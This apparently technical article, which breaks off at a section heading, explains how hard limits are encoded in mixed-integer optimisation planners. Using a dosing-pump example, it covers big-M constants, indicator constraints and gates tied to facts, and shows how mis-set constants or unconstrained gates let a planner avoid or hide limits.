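# Enforcing hard limits on optimising AI planners through formal encodings

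## What a hard limit on a planner is

An optimising planner is a program that solves an optimisation problem to find the available plan that scores best on a stated objective, such as profit or travel time. Such planners decide which power stations run tomorrow, how a robot crosses a warehouse and in what order a factory handles its jobs. A hard limit is a constraint that every plan must satisfy, however much breaking it would improve the score. Engineers write the limit into the optimisation problem, usually as an inequality, so that the planner excludes forbidden plans from the comparison. A well-known weakness of this method is that the planner applies the limit as written, so it can choose a plan that satisfies the written limit but breaks the intended one.

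### Planning as an optimisation problem

The problem an optimising planner solves has four parts. The action variables are the numbers the planner may choose. A model of consequences predicts what follows from each choice, and the objective scores the result. The constraints are conditions every plan must meet, and the plans that meet all of them make up the feasible set.

*Optimal Mixed Discrete-Continuous Planning for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Chen, Williams and Fan, 2021) describes a Mars mission that has all four. An astronaut must reach an observation point and a rover must reach a charging station. The action variables are the velocities of both, plus commands such as boarding, stopping and charging. The model tracks positions and battery level, and the battery drains twice as fast in one type of terrain. The objective is to minimise total time. The constraints exclude any plan that enters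 a forbidden area or empties the battery away from the station. The astronaut could feasibly walk, but a faster plan is for the rover to charge first and then fetch the astronaut.

A much smaller case is enough to show how limits work. A planner sets the flow x of a dosing pump, in litres an hour. The pump can deliver 100, and each litre earns 3. Under the site's rules the pump may run only with an authorisation, which costs 100 an hour and allows at most 40 litres an hour. Let y be 1 if the planner buys the authorisation and 0 if it does not. The whole problem is then:

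maximise 3x − 100y
subject to x ≤ 40y, 0 ≤ x ≤ 100, y = 0 or 1

If y = 0, the first constraint forces the flow x to zero, so the profit is zero. If y = 1, each extra litre adds 3 to the profit, so the best flow is the limit of 40, and the profit is 120 − 100 = 20. The best legal plan is therefore y = 1, x = 40. The variable y is a gate because it switches the flow on or off. The flow x is the gated variable, and 40 is its cap.

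### Mixed-integer linear programs and how solvers treat them

The pump problem is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Its objective and constraints use weighted sums of the variables, and some variables must be whole numbers. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics*, a primer from the maker of a widely used solver, describes a 0/1 variable as a decision whether to take some action, such as building a warehouse. Without the whole-number requirement, the problem would be an ordinary linear program, which computers solve quickly. No known method solves every MILP quickly, and solvers start by solving an easier problem.

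That easier problem is the relaxation, in which the gates may take fractional values. Suppose the pump's engineer had written the site's rule as two constraints, x ≤ 100y (no flow without authorisation) and x ≤ 40. The legal plans are the same as before. But if y can be fractional, the best answer is x = 40 with y = 0.4, which buys two fifths of an authorisation for 40 and makes a profit of 80. No real plan can do this, but the 80 is still useful as an upper bound, because the relaxation allows every plan the real problem allows, so no real plan can earn more.

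The solver now branches, using a procedure called branch-and-bound. It solves the problem once with y fixed at 0, for a profit of 0, and once with y fixed at 1, for a profit of 20. In a larger problem it keeps splitting. In Gurobi's example, a whole-number variable comes out at 5.7, so the solver replaces the problem with two, one with the variable at most 5 and one with it at least 6. The solver keeps the best whole-number plan found so far, called the incumbent. It drops a branch if the branch contains no feasible plan or if its relaxation scores no better than the incumbent. When no open branch could beat the incumbent, the solver has proved that the incumbent is optimal.

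With the original constraint, x ≤ 40y, the relaxation immediately gives y = 1 and x = 40, so the solver doesn't need to branch. Two encodings can therefore permit the same plans but require very different amounts of computation. (Practitioners call the 100 in x ≤ 100y a big-M constant.) Vossen, Ball and colleagues measured this effect on standard planning problems in *Applying Integer Programming to AI Planning*. On one logistics problem, a direct translation from logic took 1,179 branching nodes and 101 seconds, while an encoding with a tighter relaxation took 40 nodes and under 6 seconds.

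The number of variables in a model is a poor guide to how long it takes to solve. In a talk on its solver's performance, Gurobi (2022) reported a model with about 3.4 million 0/1 variables that the solver finished in 70 seconds, and another with 56 variables that it could not finish in 10,000 seconds. Presolve, the round of simplifications before the search, had reduced the larger model to nothing. Because solving time is hard to predict, a planner with a deadline may have to stop early. If it has an incumbent by then, that plan already satisfies every constraint, to within the solver's numerical tolerances, so stopping early can reduce profit but does not break the hard limit.

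### A limit against a price

Planning research has long distinguished hard constraints from soft ones. Under the usual definitions, given in *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), violating a hard constraint makes a solution unacceptable, while violating a soft one only makes it worse. The common way to write a soft constraint is to add a penalty to the objective for each unit of violation.

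In a variation on the pump example, authorisation is still compulsory, but a penalty on every litre above 40 replaces the cap. With a penalty of 2, each extra litre adds 3 to the objective and subtracts 2, so the planner runs the pump at full capacity. With a penalty of 4, each extra litre has a net loss of 1, so the planner stays at 40. If someone then mistakenly enters the value of a litre as 5, each extra litre has a net gain of 1, and the planner runs the pump at full capacity again.

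| How the problem states the limit | Value of a litre in the objective | Flow chosen | Profit as the planner computes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap at 40 | 3 | 40 | 20 |
| Charge of 2 per litre above 40 | 3 | 100 | 80 |
| Charge of 4 per litre above 40 | 3 | 40 | 20 |
| Charge of 4 per litre above 40 | 5 (error) | 100 | 160 |
| Hard cap at 40 | 5 (error) | 40 | 100 |

The error inflates the reported profit under the hard cap but doesn't change the flow. Under the charge, the error leads the planner to run the pump at two and a half times its legal rate. That plan scored 160, but at the true value of 3 it is worth −40.

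The threshold lies between 2 and 4 because the best plan would earn 3 more if the rule allowed 41 litres instead of 40. Economists call that figure the limit's dual price. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a theorem that, for well-behaved (convex) problems, the penalised problem and the hard-limited one have the same best plans once the charge per unit of excess is greater than the dual price. With the authorisation bought, the pump satisfies the theorem's conditions, so a charge of 4 is enough when the dual price is 3. The mistaken objective raises the dual price to 5, so a charge of 4 is no longer enough.

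A penalty can therefore act as a hard limit if it is high enough, but how high it must be depends on the dual price, which comes from the objective. Whoever sets the penalty has to know how much the planner could ever gain from breaking the rule, including under objectives that contain mistakes. Control engineers face a version of this problem. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* notes that the guarantee may fail if the penalty term is too small, and that a large one may do harm of its own.

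Some penalties cannot reproduce the limit, whatever their weight. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise the habit in deep learning of adding the constrained quantity itself to the objective with a fixed weight, which penalises the whole quantity and not just the excess. For the pump, this would mean a penalty on every litre. Below 2 per litre the planner runs the pump at 100, and above 2 it leaves the pump off, so no penalty of this kind makes 40 the best plan. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the same jump occurs in a small curved problem, where each weight gives either a plan that breaks the limit or one that stays further inside it than necessary and does worse on the objective. They exempt the classical penalties that apply only to violations, so their proof does not apply to the penalty on litres above 40.

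Their other complaint is that a weight sets how much of one quantity the planner will trade for another but doesn't set a level for either, and I think this applies to any fixed penalty.

Anyone can check the flow meter to see whether a cap of 40 is being met, and raising the cap to 60 visibly changes the rule. Lowering a penalty from 4 to 2 also relaxes the rule, but it can pass for routine tuning.

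Hard limits also have a drawback when they conflict with each other. If a contract obliged the site to supply at least 50 litres an hour, the cap of 40 would leave the feasible set empty and the planner would return no plan. The penalised version would run at 50 and incur a penalty of 40 for the excess. That is better if the limit is really a preference, but Ramirez and colleagues confine their argument to requirements that are not negotiable. Many models contain both hard limits and preferences. GAMS's *Soft Constraints*, part of the manual for a modelling language, gives a formula that keeps some constraints as they are and moves others into the objective with weights.

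A rule that a user types into a language model's prompt is a soft constraint. Lee and colleagues point out that such a rule influences the output but nothing enforces it. It does not even have a stated penalty for violations.

### Why the planner ends up at the limit

The pump's best plan is exactly at its cap, which is typical. If a plan is strictly inside the feasible set, a small step in the direction that improves the objective raises its score and keeps it feasible, so the original plan was not the best. With a linear objective, the same argument applies after each step until a constraint prevents further improvement. Whole-number variables change little, because once the gates have their values, the remaining quantities still reach their limits.

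An error in a limit therefore usually affects the plan. If someone types 60 for the cap, the planner runs the pump at 60 and reports a profit of 80. If someone types 400, the pump's own capacity becomes the only limit and the planner runs it at 100. Neither mistake would have affected a human operator who habitually ran the pump at 35. An error in the other direction is harder to notice. With a cap of 30, the planner leaves the pump off, because it takes 33⅓ litres to earn back the authorisation's cost of 100. The output is a legal plan with zero profit and no sign that a better legal plan exists.

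The argument does not hold when a curved objective peaks inside the feasible set, for instance if the site had no use for more than 35 litres an hour. The cap would then have no effect until demand rose, even if it were set wrongly.

### From logic to integer programs

Planning in artificial intelligence began as a branch of logic. STRIPS, a planning system from 1971, described a state of the world as a list of facts and an action as a list of preconditions and effects, and most later planners kept that notation. Meanwhile, operations research, the study of industrial and military decisions, had based its planning on linear and integer programs. *Integer optimization models of AI planning problems* (Kautz and Walser, 2000) describes a resulting division of labour in which AI researchers mostly asked whether any plan would reach the goal, while operations researchers asked which plan cost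 the least.

In the 1990s a planner called SATPLAN translated whole planning problems into propositional logic, where every variable is true or false, and gave them to general-purpose solvers. It did well on purely logical puzzles but was badly suited to problems involving quantities. Vossen and colleagues cite an 18-term inequality, of the kind used to express a capacity, that takes one line in an integer program but expands into 117,520 logical clauses.

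Kautz and Walser therefore encoded planning as integer programming. Each possible action at each time step became a 0/1 variable, and a logical rule such as "p or not q" became the inequality p + (1 − q) ≥ 1. Resources became numeric variables with a fixed minimum and maximum. Their main example was an aircraft that carries passengers between cities on as little fuel as possible. The amount of fuel it takes on must be zero unless the refuelling action occurs. They wrote this as amount ≤ tank capacity × refuel, where refuel is the action's 0/1 variable, which is the same form as the pump's constraint.

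In tests by Vossen and colleagues, a logic-based planner was usually faster than the newer integer program. On one logistics problem it took 79 seconds, compared with 1,400 for the integer program. However, the integer program solved a block-stacking problem on which the logic-based planner had found nothing in ten hours. The integer encoding also made it possible to include numbers and an objective in the same problem as the logic.

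Planners with those needs use mixed-integer programming today. In electricity dispatch, a generator is on or off, costs money to start and has a maximum output once running, like the pump. In robotics, *A MILP-Based Solution to Multi-Agent Motion Planning and Collision Avoidance* (Jaitly, Cline and Farzan, 2025) plans for several robots at once, with speed limits and minimum distances as hard constraints and 0/1 variables that select the direction in which two robots keep apart. *Optimal Constrained Task Planning as Mixed Integer Programming* (Adu-Bredu et al., 2022) puts a robot's entire task, both the choice of actions and their numerical details, into one mixed-integer program and runs the resulting plans on a humanoid robot. Scheduling has the same structure, with machines that take one job at a time.

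In the newest group, language models write the optimisation problem and a solver solves it. *M³P-R1* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to turn descriptions of robot tasks into mixed-integer programs, with rewards that depended on what the solver returned. The model succeeded on 91.7% of tasks with one kind of movement and 80.9% of tasks that combined several. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) gave small language models a restricted vocabulary for scheduling problems, in which a constraint is hard unless the model explicitly declares it a penalty. The best of these models produced feasible schedules for 55.3% of 300 problems, compared with 23.7% when it wrote schedules directly.

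In both systems the limit is only as reliable as the translation. Sharma and Sharma write that "A solver optimizes only the formalization it receives", and omitting one relation changes the feasible set without any error message. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a smaller error, in which "exactly two" in the problem description becomes "at most two" in the model, so the solver will choose none if that gives a better objective value.

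## Writing an on/off limit with a large constant

The pump's constraint x ≤ 40y makes the flow depend on one yes/no decision. Real sites also have rules such as a lower limit during maintenance, or a choice between two safe ranges. Engineers can write nearly all of these rules with two patterns, the gated variable and the conditional limit. Each pattern contains a constant that someone has to choose, and the solver gives no warning if it is badly chosen.

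### The gated variable and the conditional limit

The gated variable has the form

x ≤ U·y, with x ≥ 0

As in the pump's constraint, y = 0 forces x to zero and y = 1 allows anything up to U. A positive flow also forces y to be 1. MathWorks' software documentation introduces the pattern for this second use, as a way to make a 0/1 variable record that some quantity is positive. If the pump could also run backwards at up to 10 litres an hour, the engineer would need to add x ≥ −10y, because x ≤ U·y alone allows reverse flow when y = 0.

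The conditional limit switches a whole constraint on or off:

a·x ≤ b + M(1 − y)

Here a·x is any weighted sum of the planner's quantities. With y = 1, the last term vanishes and the limit a·x ≤ b applies. With y = 0, the inequality becomes a·x ≤ b + M, which should exclude nothing, so b + M must be at least the largest value a·x can legitimately take. The smallest valid M is therefore that largest value minus b. *Learning Mixed-Integer Convex Optimization Strategies for Robot Planning and Control* (Cauligi, Culbertson and colleagues, 2020) uses the same form with b = 0, so its M is the largest value of the left-hand side. The gated variable is the special case "if y = 0, then x ≤ 0", with U as its M.

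Suppose the site has a maintenance mode in which the flow may be at most 5 litres an hour. Let m be 1 during maintenance and 0 otherwise. The constraint is

x ≤ 5 + M(1 − m)

The cap x ≤ 40y still applies, so the flow can never exceed 40 and the smallest valid M is 40 − 5 = 35. When m = 1, the flow is at most 5. When m = 0, it is at most 40, which the cap already requires.

An M of 35 is correct only while the cap is 40. If the site raises the cap to 60 and nobody updates the maintenance constraint, the planner will still stop at 40. An M of 95, calculated from the pump's capacity of 100, would still work after the change. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021), on computing which states a system can reach, notes that modellers choose these constants for a range of states and inputs they define. Outside that range, a constraint that is switched off may still exclude some states or inputs.

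### Building rules out of gates

The general scheme comes from control engineering. Bemporad and Morari (1999), in *Control of systems integrating logic, dynamics, and constraints*, describe a machine and its operating rules together. Linear equations describe how the machine changes over time, and linear inequalities, some with whole-number variables, express the logic and the limits. Morari, in *Hybrid System Analysis and Control via Mixed Integer Optimization*, gives the translation rules in a table. If d₁ and d₂ are gates for two statements, "d₁ or d₂" becomes d₁ + d₂ ≥ 1, "exactly one of them" becomes d₁ + d₂ = 1, and "if d₁ then d₂" becomes d₁ ≤ d₂. A longer condition is first rewritten as a list of "or" clauses that must all hold, and each clause then becomes one inequality of the kind Kautz and Walser used. *Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Control Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*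 reduces a condition on six 0/1 variables to three inequalities.

These rules connect gates to each other, and the conditional limit connects gates to physical quantities. Suppose the pump vibrates badly at middling speeds, so the flow must be either at most 5 or at least 20. Each half of the rule gets a gate and a constant of its own:

x ≤ 5 + 35(1 − p)
x ≥ 20 − 20(1 − q)
p + q ≥ 1

With p = 1 the flow is at most 5, and with q = 1 it is at least 20. A flow of 12 would need both gates at 0, which the last line forbids. The planner may choose which half of the "or" to satisfy.

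*CoCo* (Cauligi, Culbertson and colleagues, 2021) keeps a robot out of a rectangular obstacle with four limits, which require the robot to be to the left of the rectangle, to its right, above it or below it. Each limit has a gate that switches it off when the gate equals 1. At most three of the four gates may equal 1, so at least one limit must hold. If n gates instead enforce their limits when they equal 1, requiring their sum to be at least n − k lets the planner drop at most k of the limits. *A Long-Short-Term Mixed-Integer Formulation for Highway Lane Change Planning* (2024) requires at least one of N conditions to hold.

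An "at most k of n" limit can also apply to actions. If three pumps share a power supply that can run only two at once, the constraints are xᵢ ≤ 40yᵢ for each pump and y₁ + y₂ + y₃ ≤ 2. A positive flow xᵢ forces its gate yᵢ to 1, so the planner can't run a pump without counting it. If at least two pumps must run, y₁ + y₂ + y₃ ≥ 2 is not enough, because the planner can set two gates to 1 and leave every flow at zero. The model also needs a minimum flow, such as xᵢ ≥ 10yᵢ, so that a gate at 1 forces its pump to run.

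For an if-then rule between two quantities, YALMIP's *Logics and integer-programming representations*, a guide from the makers of a modelling toolbox, recommends an extra gate in the middle. Suppose any flow above 20 requires ventilation v of at least 10. The constraints are

x ≤ 20 + 20z
v ≥ 10z

A flow of 21 is impossible with z = 0, so z must be 1, and the ventilation must then be at least 10. The planner may also set z = 1 at a flow of 15, but this would only add unnecessary ventilation. According to YALMIP, the modeller needs to encode only the direction from the condition to the gate. The same holds for two conditions joined by "and". If the flow must stay at or below 5 whenever a technician is present (t = 1) and the hatch is open (h = 1), the constraints r ≥ t + h − 1 and x ≤ 5 + 35(1 − r) are enough. When both conditions hold, r must be 1. Otherwise, the planner may still set r =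 1, but it gains nothing by restricting the flow.

### What a wrong constant does

A forbidden action gets through most directly when a modeller treats the big-M constant as the cap. Suppose the modeller writes x ≤ 1000y for "no flow without authorisation" but forgets the separate legal cap, x ≤ 40. The pump still stays off without authorisation, but once flow is authorised, the constraint allows 1,000 litres an hour and only the pump's capacity limits it. The planner runs the pump at its capacity of 100 and reports a profit of 200. A test that checks only whether the gate blocks unauthorised flow would pass. The constant is a valid bound because no legal flow exceeds 1,000, but a valid bound can be far above the legal limit. Including x ≤ 40 as a separate constraint keeps the flow legal however large the constant is.

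A constant that is too small has the opposite effect on a plan. The maintenance constraint shows this for a normal hour, with m = 0:

| M in x ≤ 5 + M(1 − m) | Highest flow the model allows | Flow chosen | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 35 | 35 | 5 |
| 35 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 95 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

With M = 20 the planner can sell at most 25 litres, too few to pay for the authorisation, so it leaves the pump off, as it did with the mistyped cap of 30. The output doesn't show that a constraint meant only for maintenance has stopped normal dosing. Tests with m = 1 wouldn't find the fault either, because M then has no effect. Li and colleagues similarly point out that when a language model writes an optimisation model, matching a known best value on one instance doesn't show that the constraints are right.

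In the obstacle example, a constant that is too small blocks off free space. Suppose the room is 10 metres wide, with an obstacle between the 2-metre and 4-metre marks. The limit "stay to the left" is x ≤ 2 + Mδ, where δ = 1 switches it off, so M must be at least 8 for the robot to reach the far side of the room. With M = 5, the robot can never go past the 7-metre mark, even though the obstacle ends at 4 metres.

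A reasonable-looking rule of thumb can give a constant that is too small. For a comparison between x and y, Gurobi suggests using the largest absolute value among their bounds, and says this often works well. It does in Gurobi's example, where x runs from 0 to 10 and y from 0 to 5. If x ran from −10 to 10 and y from −5 to 5, the rule would still give 10, but x and y could differ by as much as 15. The pair x = 10, y = −5 would then be infeasible whatever the gate's value.

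If the constant M is too small, it can remove every plan, as the page *BigM Threshold* in LINDO's solver manual warns. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) proves exactly when this happens in one family of models. In these models, the probability that a constraint fails must be at most ε for every probability distribution within a distance θ of the observed data. The encoding has a feasible solution if and only if M is at least θ/ε. With θ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, M must be at least 2. If an engineer then lowers ε to 0.01 for safety, the required M rises to 10, and a model with M = 5 becomes infeasible. Infeasibility is easy to notice, but a feasible model may still have lost its better solutions, so the paper recommends setting M above θ/ε.

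In a plan, an M that is too small can't allow a forbidden action on its own, because it only removes options. (Doing nothing may still be dangerous, for instance if the pump doses disinfectant.) But it can hide a danger when engineers use the same constraints to check for one. Morari describes using such models for verification, including checking whether an emergency shutdown procedure is correct. Suppose a pipe downstream of the pump can take only 30 litres an hour. An engineer removes profit from the objective and uses the solver to find the highest flow the site's rules permit. With M = 35 the answer is 40, so the pipe could burst. If M is 20, the model excludes permitted flows above 25, and the engineer wrongly concludes that the pipe is safe.

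The same mistake in the same constraint cost the planner 20 an hour in lost profit, but in the safety check it hides a burst pipe. In a search for the worst case, finding no dangerous case counts as evidence of safety, so removing legal cases is the dangerous error. A missing cap would instead produce a false alarm, because the search would report a flow of 100 and someone would presumably investigate.

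A constant that is larger than necessary but still valid leaves the set of legal plans unchanged. What it weakens is the relaxation. At a flow of 20, the constraint x ≤ 40y forces y to be at least 0.5, so the relaxed plan pays at least half the cost of an authorisation. With x ≤ 1000y, a y of 0.02 is enough, and the relaxed plan pays 2 instead of 50. The effect on the solver's upper bound is large, even with the cap of 40 on a separate line:

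| U in x ≤ U·y | Smallest y that allows a flow of 20 | Best profit in the relaxation | Best real profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 80 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 116 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 119.996 | 20 |

This hardly matters with one gate, but with several hundred, a bound of 116 on a plan worth 20 lets the solver drop very few branches. *Optimal Design for Multinomial Logit Model with Applications to Best Assortment Identification* (2026) notes that solving time often depends heavily on how tight these constants are, and that replacing them with smaller valid ones removes no legitimate solution.

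*Mixed-Integer Second-Order Cone Formulations for the Euclidean Bottleneck Steiner Tree Problem* (2026) gives an example of tightening the constants. The task is to connect fixed points in a network, adding some junctions whose positions the solver chooses, so that the longest link is as short as possible. The diameter of the whole region is a valid constant for every possible link. But a link between two fixed points has a known length, which can be its constant, and for other links the distance to the farthest fixed point is a tighter constant than the diameter. The paper proves that the relaxation's bound is never worse with these separate constants than with the uniform one. The bound may not improve, because the constants that were lowered may not have been affecting it.

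A very large constant can also let flow through when the gate should be zero. Solvers accept a gate value that is only approximately zero, and a tiny fraction multiplied by a million can permit a significant flow.

### Gates that stand for facts

So far the planner has followed the maintenance limit because m had the right value. The constraint x ≤ 5 + 35(1 − m) limits the flow to 5 when m = 1, but it doesn't make m equal 1 during maintenance. If the planner can choose m, it sets m to 0, runs the pump at 40 and earns 20. With m = 1, it could sell only 5 litres, for 15, and would leave the pump off. A correct M doesn't prevent the planner from avoiding the limit this way, because setting m to 0 violates no constraint.

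The planner should be free to set a gate that represents a decision, such as whether to buy the authorisation or on which side to pass an obstacle. Maintenance is a fact about the site, so the planner shouldn't be free to set its gate. The inequality looks the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the limit alone whether the gate is safe. If the maintenance schedule is known in advance, the modeller can enter m as a fixed number before the solver starts. If the fact depends on what the planner does, the model needs a constraint that ties the gate to that fact.

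Suppose maintenance mode applies whenever the pressure across the pump's filter reaches 6 bar. The pressure P lies between 0 and 10, and the planner's model predicts it from the flow. The implication that matters is "if P ≥ 6, then m = 1", which is equivalent to "if m = 0, then P < 6". Solvers can't handle a strict inequality such as P < 6, as Gurobi's documentation points out, so the modeller has to choose a small margin ε and write P ≤ 6 − ε instead. With ε = 0.1, the conditional form is

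P ≤ 5.9 + 4.1m

If m = 0, the pressure can be at most 5.9. If m = 1, it can be anything up to 10. The reverse implication, "if m = 1, then P ≥ 6", needs no margin and is simply P ≥ 6m. Together the two constraints tie the gate to the pressure in both directions. *A Mixed-Logical-Dynamical model for Automated Driving on highways* (2018) uses the same pair in general form. For a quantity f that lies between a minimum f₀ and a maximum F, the gate δ equals 1 exactly when f ≥ c, apart from the margin:

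(c − f₀)δ ≤ f − f₀
(F − c + ε)δ ≥ f − c + ε

Putting in c = 6, f₀ = 0, F = 10 and ε = 0.1 gives back the two pump constraints. The choice of direction and margin decides which values of m the planner may use at each pressure:

| Constraints that tie m to the pressure | P = 5.0 | P = 5.95 | P = 6.0 | P = 7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| P ≥ 6m | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
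| P ≤ 5.9 + 4.1m | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | neither | 1 | 1 |
| Both, without the margin | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

P ≥ 6m alone is the wrong direction for a safety limit. It prevents the planner from setting m = 1 (maintenance) below 6 bar, but still lets it set m = 0 at 7 bar. P ≤ 5.9 + 4.1m prevents this by forcing m = 1 whenever the pressure exceeds 5.9 bar. It leaves m free at lower pressures, which is harmless as long as m = 1 only restricts the flow. If maintenance also suspended a charge for idle hours, the planner could gain by setting m = 1 at 5 bar, and the model would need both constraints.

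Without the margin, both values of m are allowed at exactly 6 bar. This matters because an optimiser tends to end up exactly on a boundary if that improves its objective. If more flow means more pressure, the best plan may well hold the pressure at 6.0 with m = 0. Gurobi says that many applications can do without the margin, but the modeller should check what happens at equality first. *Non-uniform Sampled Motion Planning for Continuous-time STL* (2020), on robots that must follow timed rules, ties each gate to a condition h ≥ 0 in both directions without a margin. At h = 0 the gate can therefore record the condition as false when it is true. This gains nothing when the plan needs the condition to hold, but a planner could exploit the gap under a rule that required the condition to be false.

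When both directions are present, neither value of m allows a pressure within the margin, such as 5.95, so the planner has to avoid the band between 5.9 and 6. If the pressure is a fixed measurement in that band, the problem has no solution. In the one-directional version, the same reading just triggers the limit slightly early. In YALMIP, the modeller has to decide on which side of the threshold a wrong activation would be preferable. For a hard limit, that is normally the side on which the limit applies.

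Quantities that come in fixed steps avoid the problem. If the gauge reads in tenths of a bar, no reading falls between 5.9 and 6.0, and the two-directional version is exact. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) uses a gate to record whether a candidate solution fails a requirement a·y ≥ b. Its margin of 1 covers every case when the quantities are integers, because a·y is then either at least b or at most b − 1. For continuous quantities, the size of ε is a compromise. Morari suggests a small tolerance, typically the machine's precision, but solvers usually allow much larger errors, so a margin that small may have no effect.

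The margin is also easy to misplace. In the Gurobi support forum thread *conditional constraint in Gurobi*, a staff member says that for the condition a ≥ b, the margin belongs in the constraint for the "false" case, a ≤ b − ε. If it were in the other constraint, as a ≥ b + ε, the gate would treat equality as false, although a ≥ b includes equality.

If no constraint ties a gate to the condition it represents, the planner can use the gate to select the wrong law of motion as well as to switch off a limit. Morari gives the example of a system whose state lies between −10 and 10. When the current state is zero or above, the next state is 0.8 times the current state, plus the control input. When the current state is below zero, the multiplier is −0.8 instead. A gate selects the formula. From a state of 5 with no input, the next state is 4. If the modeller left out the constraints that tie the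 gate to the sign of the state, the planner could select the other formula because it suited its objective. It would then predict −4, and the machine wouldn't follow the plan.

Bemporad and Morari's condition of complete well-posedness excludes this. In Morari's summary, a model is completely well-posed if the current state and the control input uniquely determine every gate and every auxiliary quantity. Their 1999 paper includes a numerical test for the condition. Roll's *Control of Systems Integrating Logic, Dynamics, and Constraints*, a set of lecture slides on that paper, also gives a weaker condition, which requires unique values only for the gates that enter the equations for the next state and the output.

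For a planner, the full condition is often too strict. The "or" constraint deliberately leaves a choice open, and P ≤ 5.9 + 4.1m harmlessly leaves m undetermined at low pressure. The weaker condition can miss the maintenance gate, because m appears only in a limit on the flow and not in any equation for what happens next. The modeller still has to decide, gate by gate, which ones represent facts, and check that the planner can't lift a limit by giving one of those gates a value that contradicts the fact.

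## Encodings that need no hand-chosen constant

A modeller can write the same on/off limits without choosing an M. Most of the alternatives still need a bound on a physical quantity, such as the pump's maximum flow, and the software calculates any switching constant from it. None of them ties a gate to the fact it represents, so a planner that may set the maintenance gate m freely can avoid the maintenance limit in every encoding below.

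### Indicator constraints

An indicator constraint states the condition directly:

m = 1 implies x ≤ 5

Gurobi's *Constraints*, a chapter of the solver's manual, defines the general form as y = 1 implies a·x ≤ b. The limit must hold when the gate y has the stated value, but the plan may violate it otherwise. That value can also be 0, so the authorisation rule becomes "y = 0 implies x ≤ 0", next to a separate cap of x ≤ 40. The modeller writes no M that could go out of date, so if the site raises the cap to 60, the modeller changes only the cap.

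Solvers have to translate the implication before they can compute with it. Mlika Zoubeir (2016), in *How to transform a big M into an SOS constraint in Gurobi?*, asked a user forum for an alternative to big-M, and Tobias Achterberg, one of Gurobi's developers, explained the translation. It adds a slack variable s ≥ 0, which lets the flow exceed the limit by up to s:

x − s ≤ 5
at most one of m and s is non-zero

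If m = 1, the slack must be zero, so the flow is at most 5. If m = 0, the slack can be as large as necessary. The second line is a special ordered set of type 1 (SOS1), a list of variables, at most one of which can be nonzero.

Presolve then looks for a bound on the slack. If the model includes the bound x ≤ 40, the slack never needs to exceed 35, so the solver can replace the second line with s ≤ 35(1 − m). Combining the two lines gives x ≤ 5 + 35(1 − m), which is the original big-M constraint with an M that the solver calculated. Gurobi makes this conversion when M is within the limit set by its *PreSOS1BigM* parameter. By default the solver chooses this limit, and a value of 0 turns the conversion off.

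When the solver finds no finite bound, or only a very large one, it leaves the SOS1 condition out of the relaxation and enforces it by branching. For the authorisation rule, the condition is that at most one of 1 − y and s may be non-zero, where x − s ≤ 0. Without this condition, the relaxation gives y = 0, x = 40 and a profit of 120. Both 1 − y and s are non-zero, so the solver creates two branches. One sets s = 0, which stops the flow and earns nothing. The other sets 1 − y = 0, which buys the authorisation and earns 20. The solver didn't need to branch with x ≤ 40y. An unconverted indicator guides the search no better than an infinitely large M would, although it avoids the numerical trouble of such a constant.

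Later in Mlika Zoubeir's thread, Achterberg points out that Gurobi can calculate M only from the constraints and bounds in the model. A modeller who knows a smaller valid value may do better to write the big-M constraint by hand. Users also can't retrieve the constants Gurobi calculates, as a staff member confirms in the support thread *How can I obtain the value of the Big-M for SOS1 constraints*, so a reviewer has to check the bounds they come from.

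Modelling software may convert the indicator constraint before the solver receives it. According to *Numerical accuracy*, in the documentation for the modelling language AMPL, solvers without native indicator support need a big-M version, with M equal to the variable's upper bound. OMMX, an open-source modelling library, calculates M from the range of the limited expression. For x − 5 with x between 0 and 100, M is 95, which is valid but looser than 35.

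AMPL also lets the user set a default M, with the advice to "use with caution". This default is still a hand-chosen constant, and it doesn't appear in the constraints it affects.

### Undeclared bounds, ordered sets and semi-continuous variables

According to *Variables and Constraints and Objectives* in the Gurobi version 11 manual, variables default to a lower bound of 0 and an infinite upper bound, and any bound above 10³⁰ counts as infinite. An integer variable with no declared upper bound is limited to 2,000,000,000, which is far too large for a useful M.

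For an indicator constraint, a missing upper bound slows the solver but doesn't weaken the limit. The default lower bound of zero can be more harmful. If the pump can run backwards at up to 10 litres an hour and the modeller forgets to set the lower bound to −10, the model contains no reverse flow. A planner only loses an option, but an engineer who uses the model to check for backflow into the water main will find none, even if it can occur.

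Modellers can also use an SOS1 condition on its own. If three pumps share a pipe that only one may use at a time, listing x₁, x₂ and x₃ as an SOS1 set expresses the rule without any gates. The solver branches by splitting the list, for example setting x₁ = 0 in one branch and x₂ = x₃ = 0 in the other. As with indicators, Gurobi often converts the set to big-M form. According to IBM's *SOS1 reformulations*, the CPLEX solver by default converts such sets only where this looks helpful. An SOS1 set can't express "at most two of three", which still needs a gate for each pump.

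A semi-continuous variable is either zero or within a stated range:

x = 0 or 10 ≤ x ≤ 40

This one declaration replaces 10y ≤ x ≤ 40y and suits equipment with a minimum running level. However, it removes the gate y, so the objective has no variable to multiply by the authorisation cost of 100 an hour. A modeller who needs that fixed cost has to put y back.

The upper bound here is also the cap, so omitting it is dangerous. If the modeller declares only the minimum of 10, the variable may be zero or anything from 10 upwards. The planner then runs the pump at its capacity of 100. If the model doesn't state that capacity either, the solver reports that profit has no maximum. A separate constraint x ≤ 40 prevents this, as it does for the gated variable.

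### The convex-hull formulation

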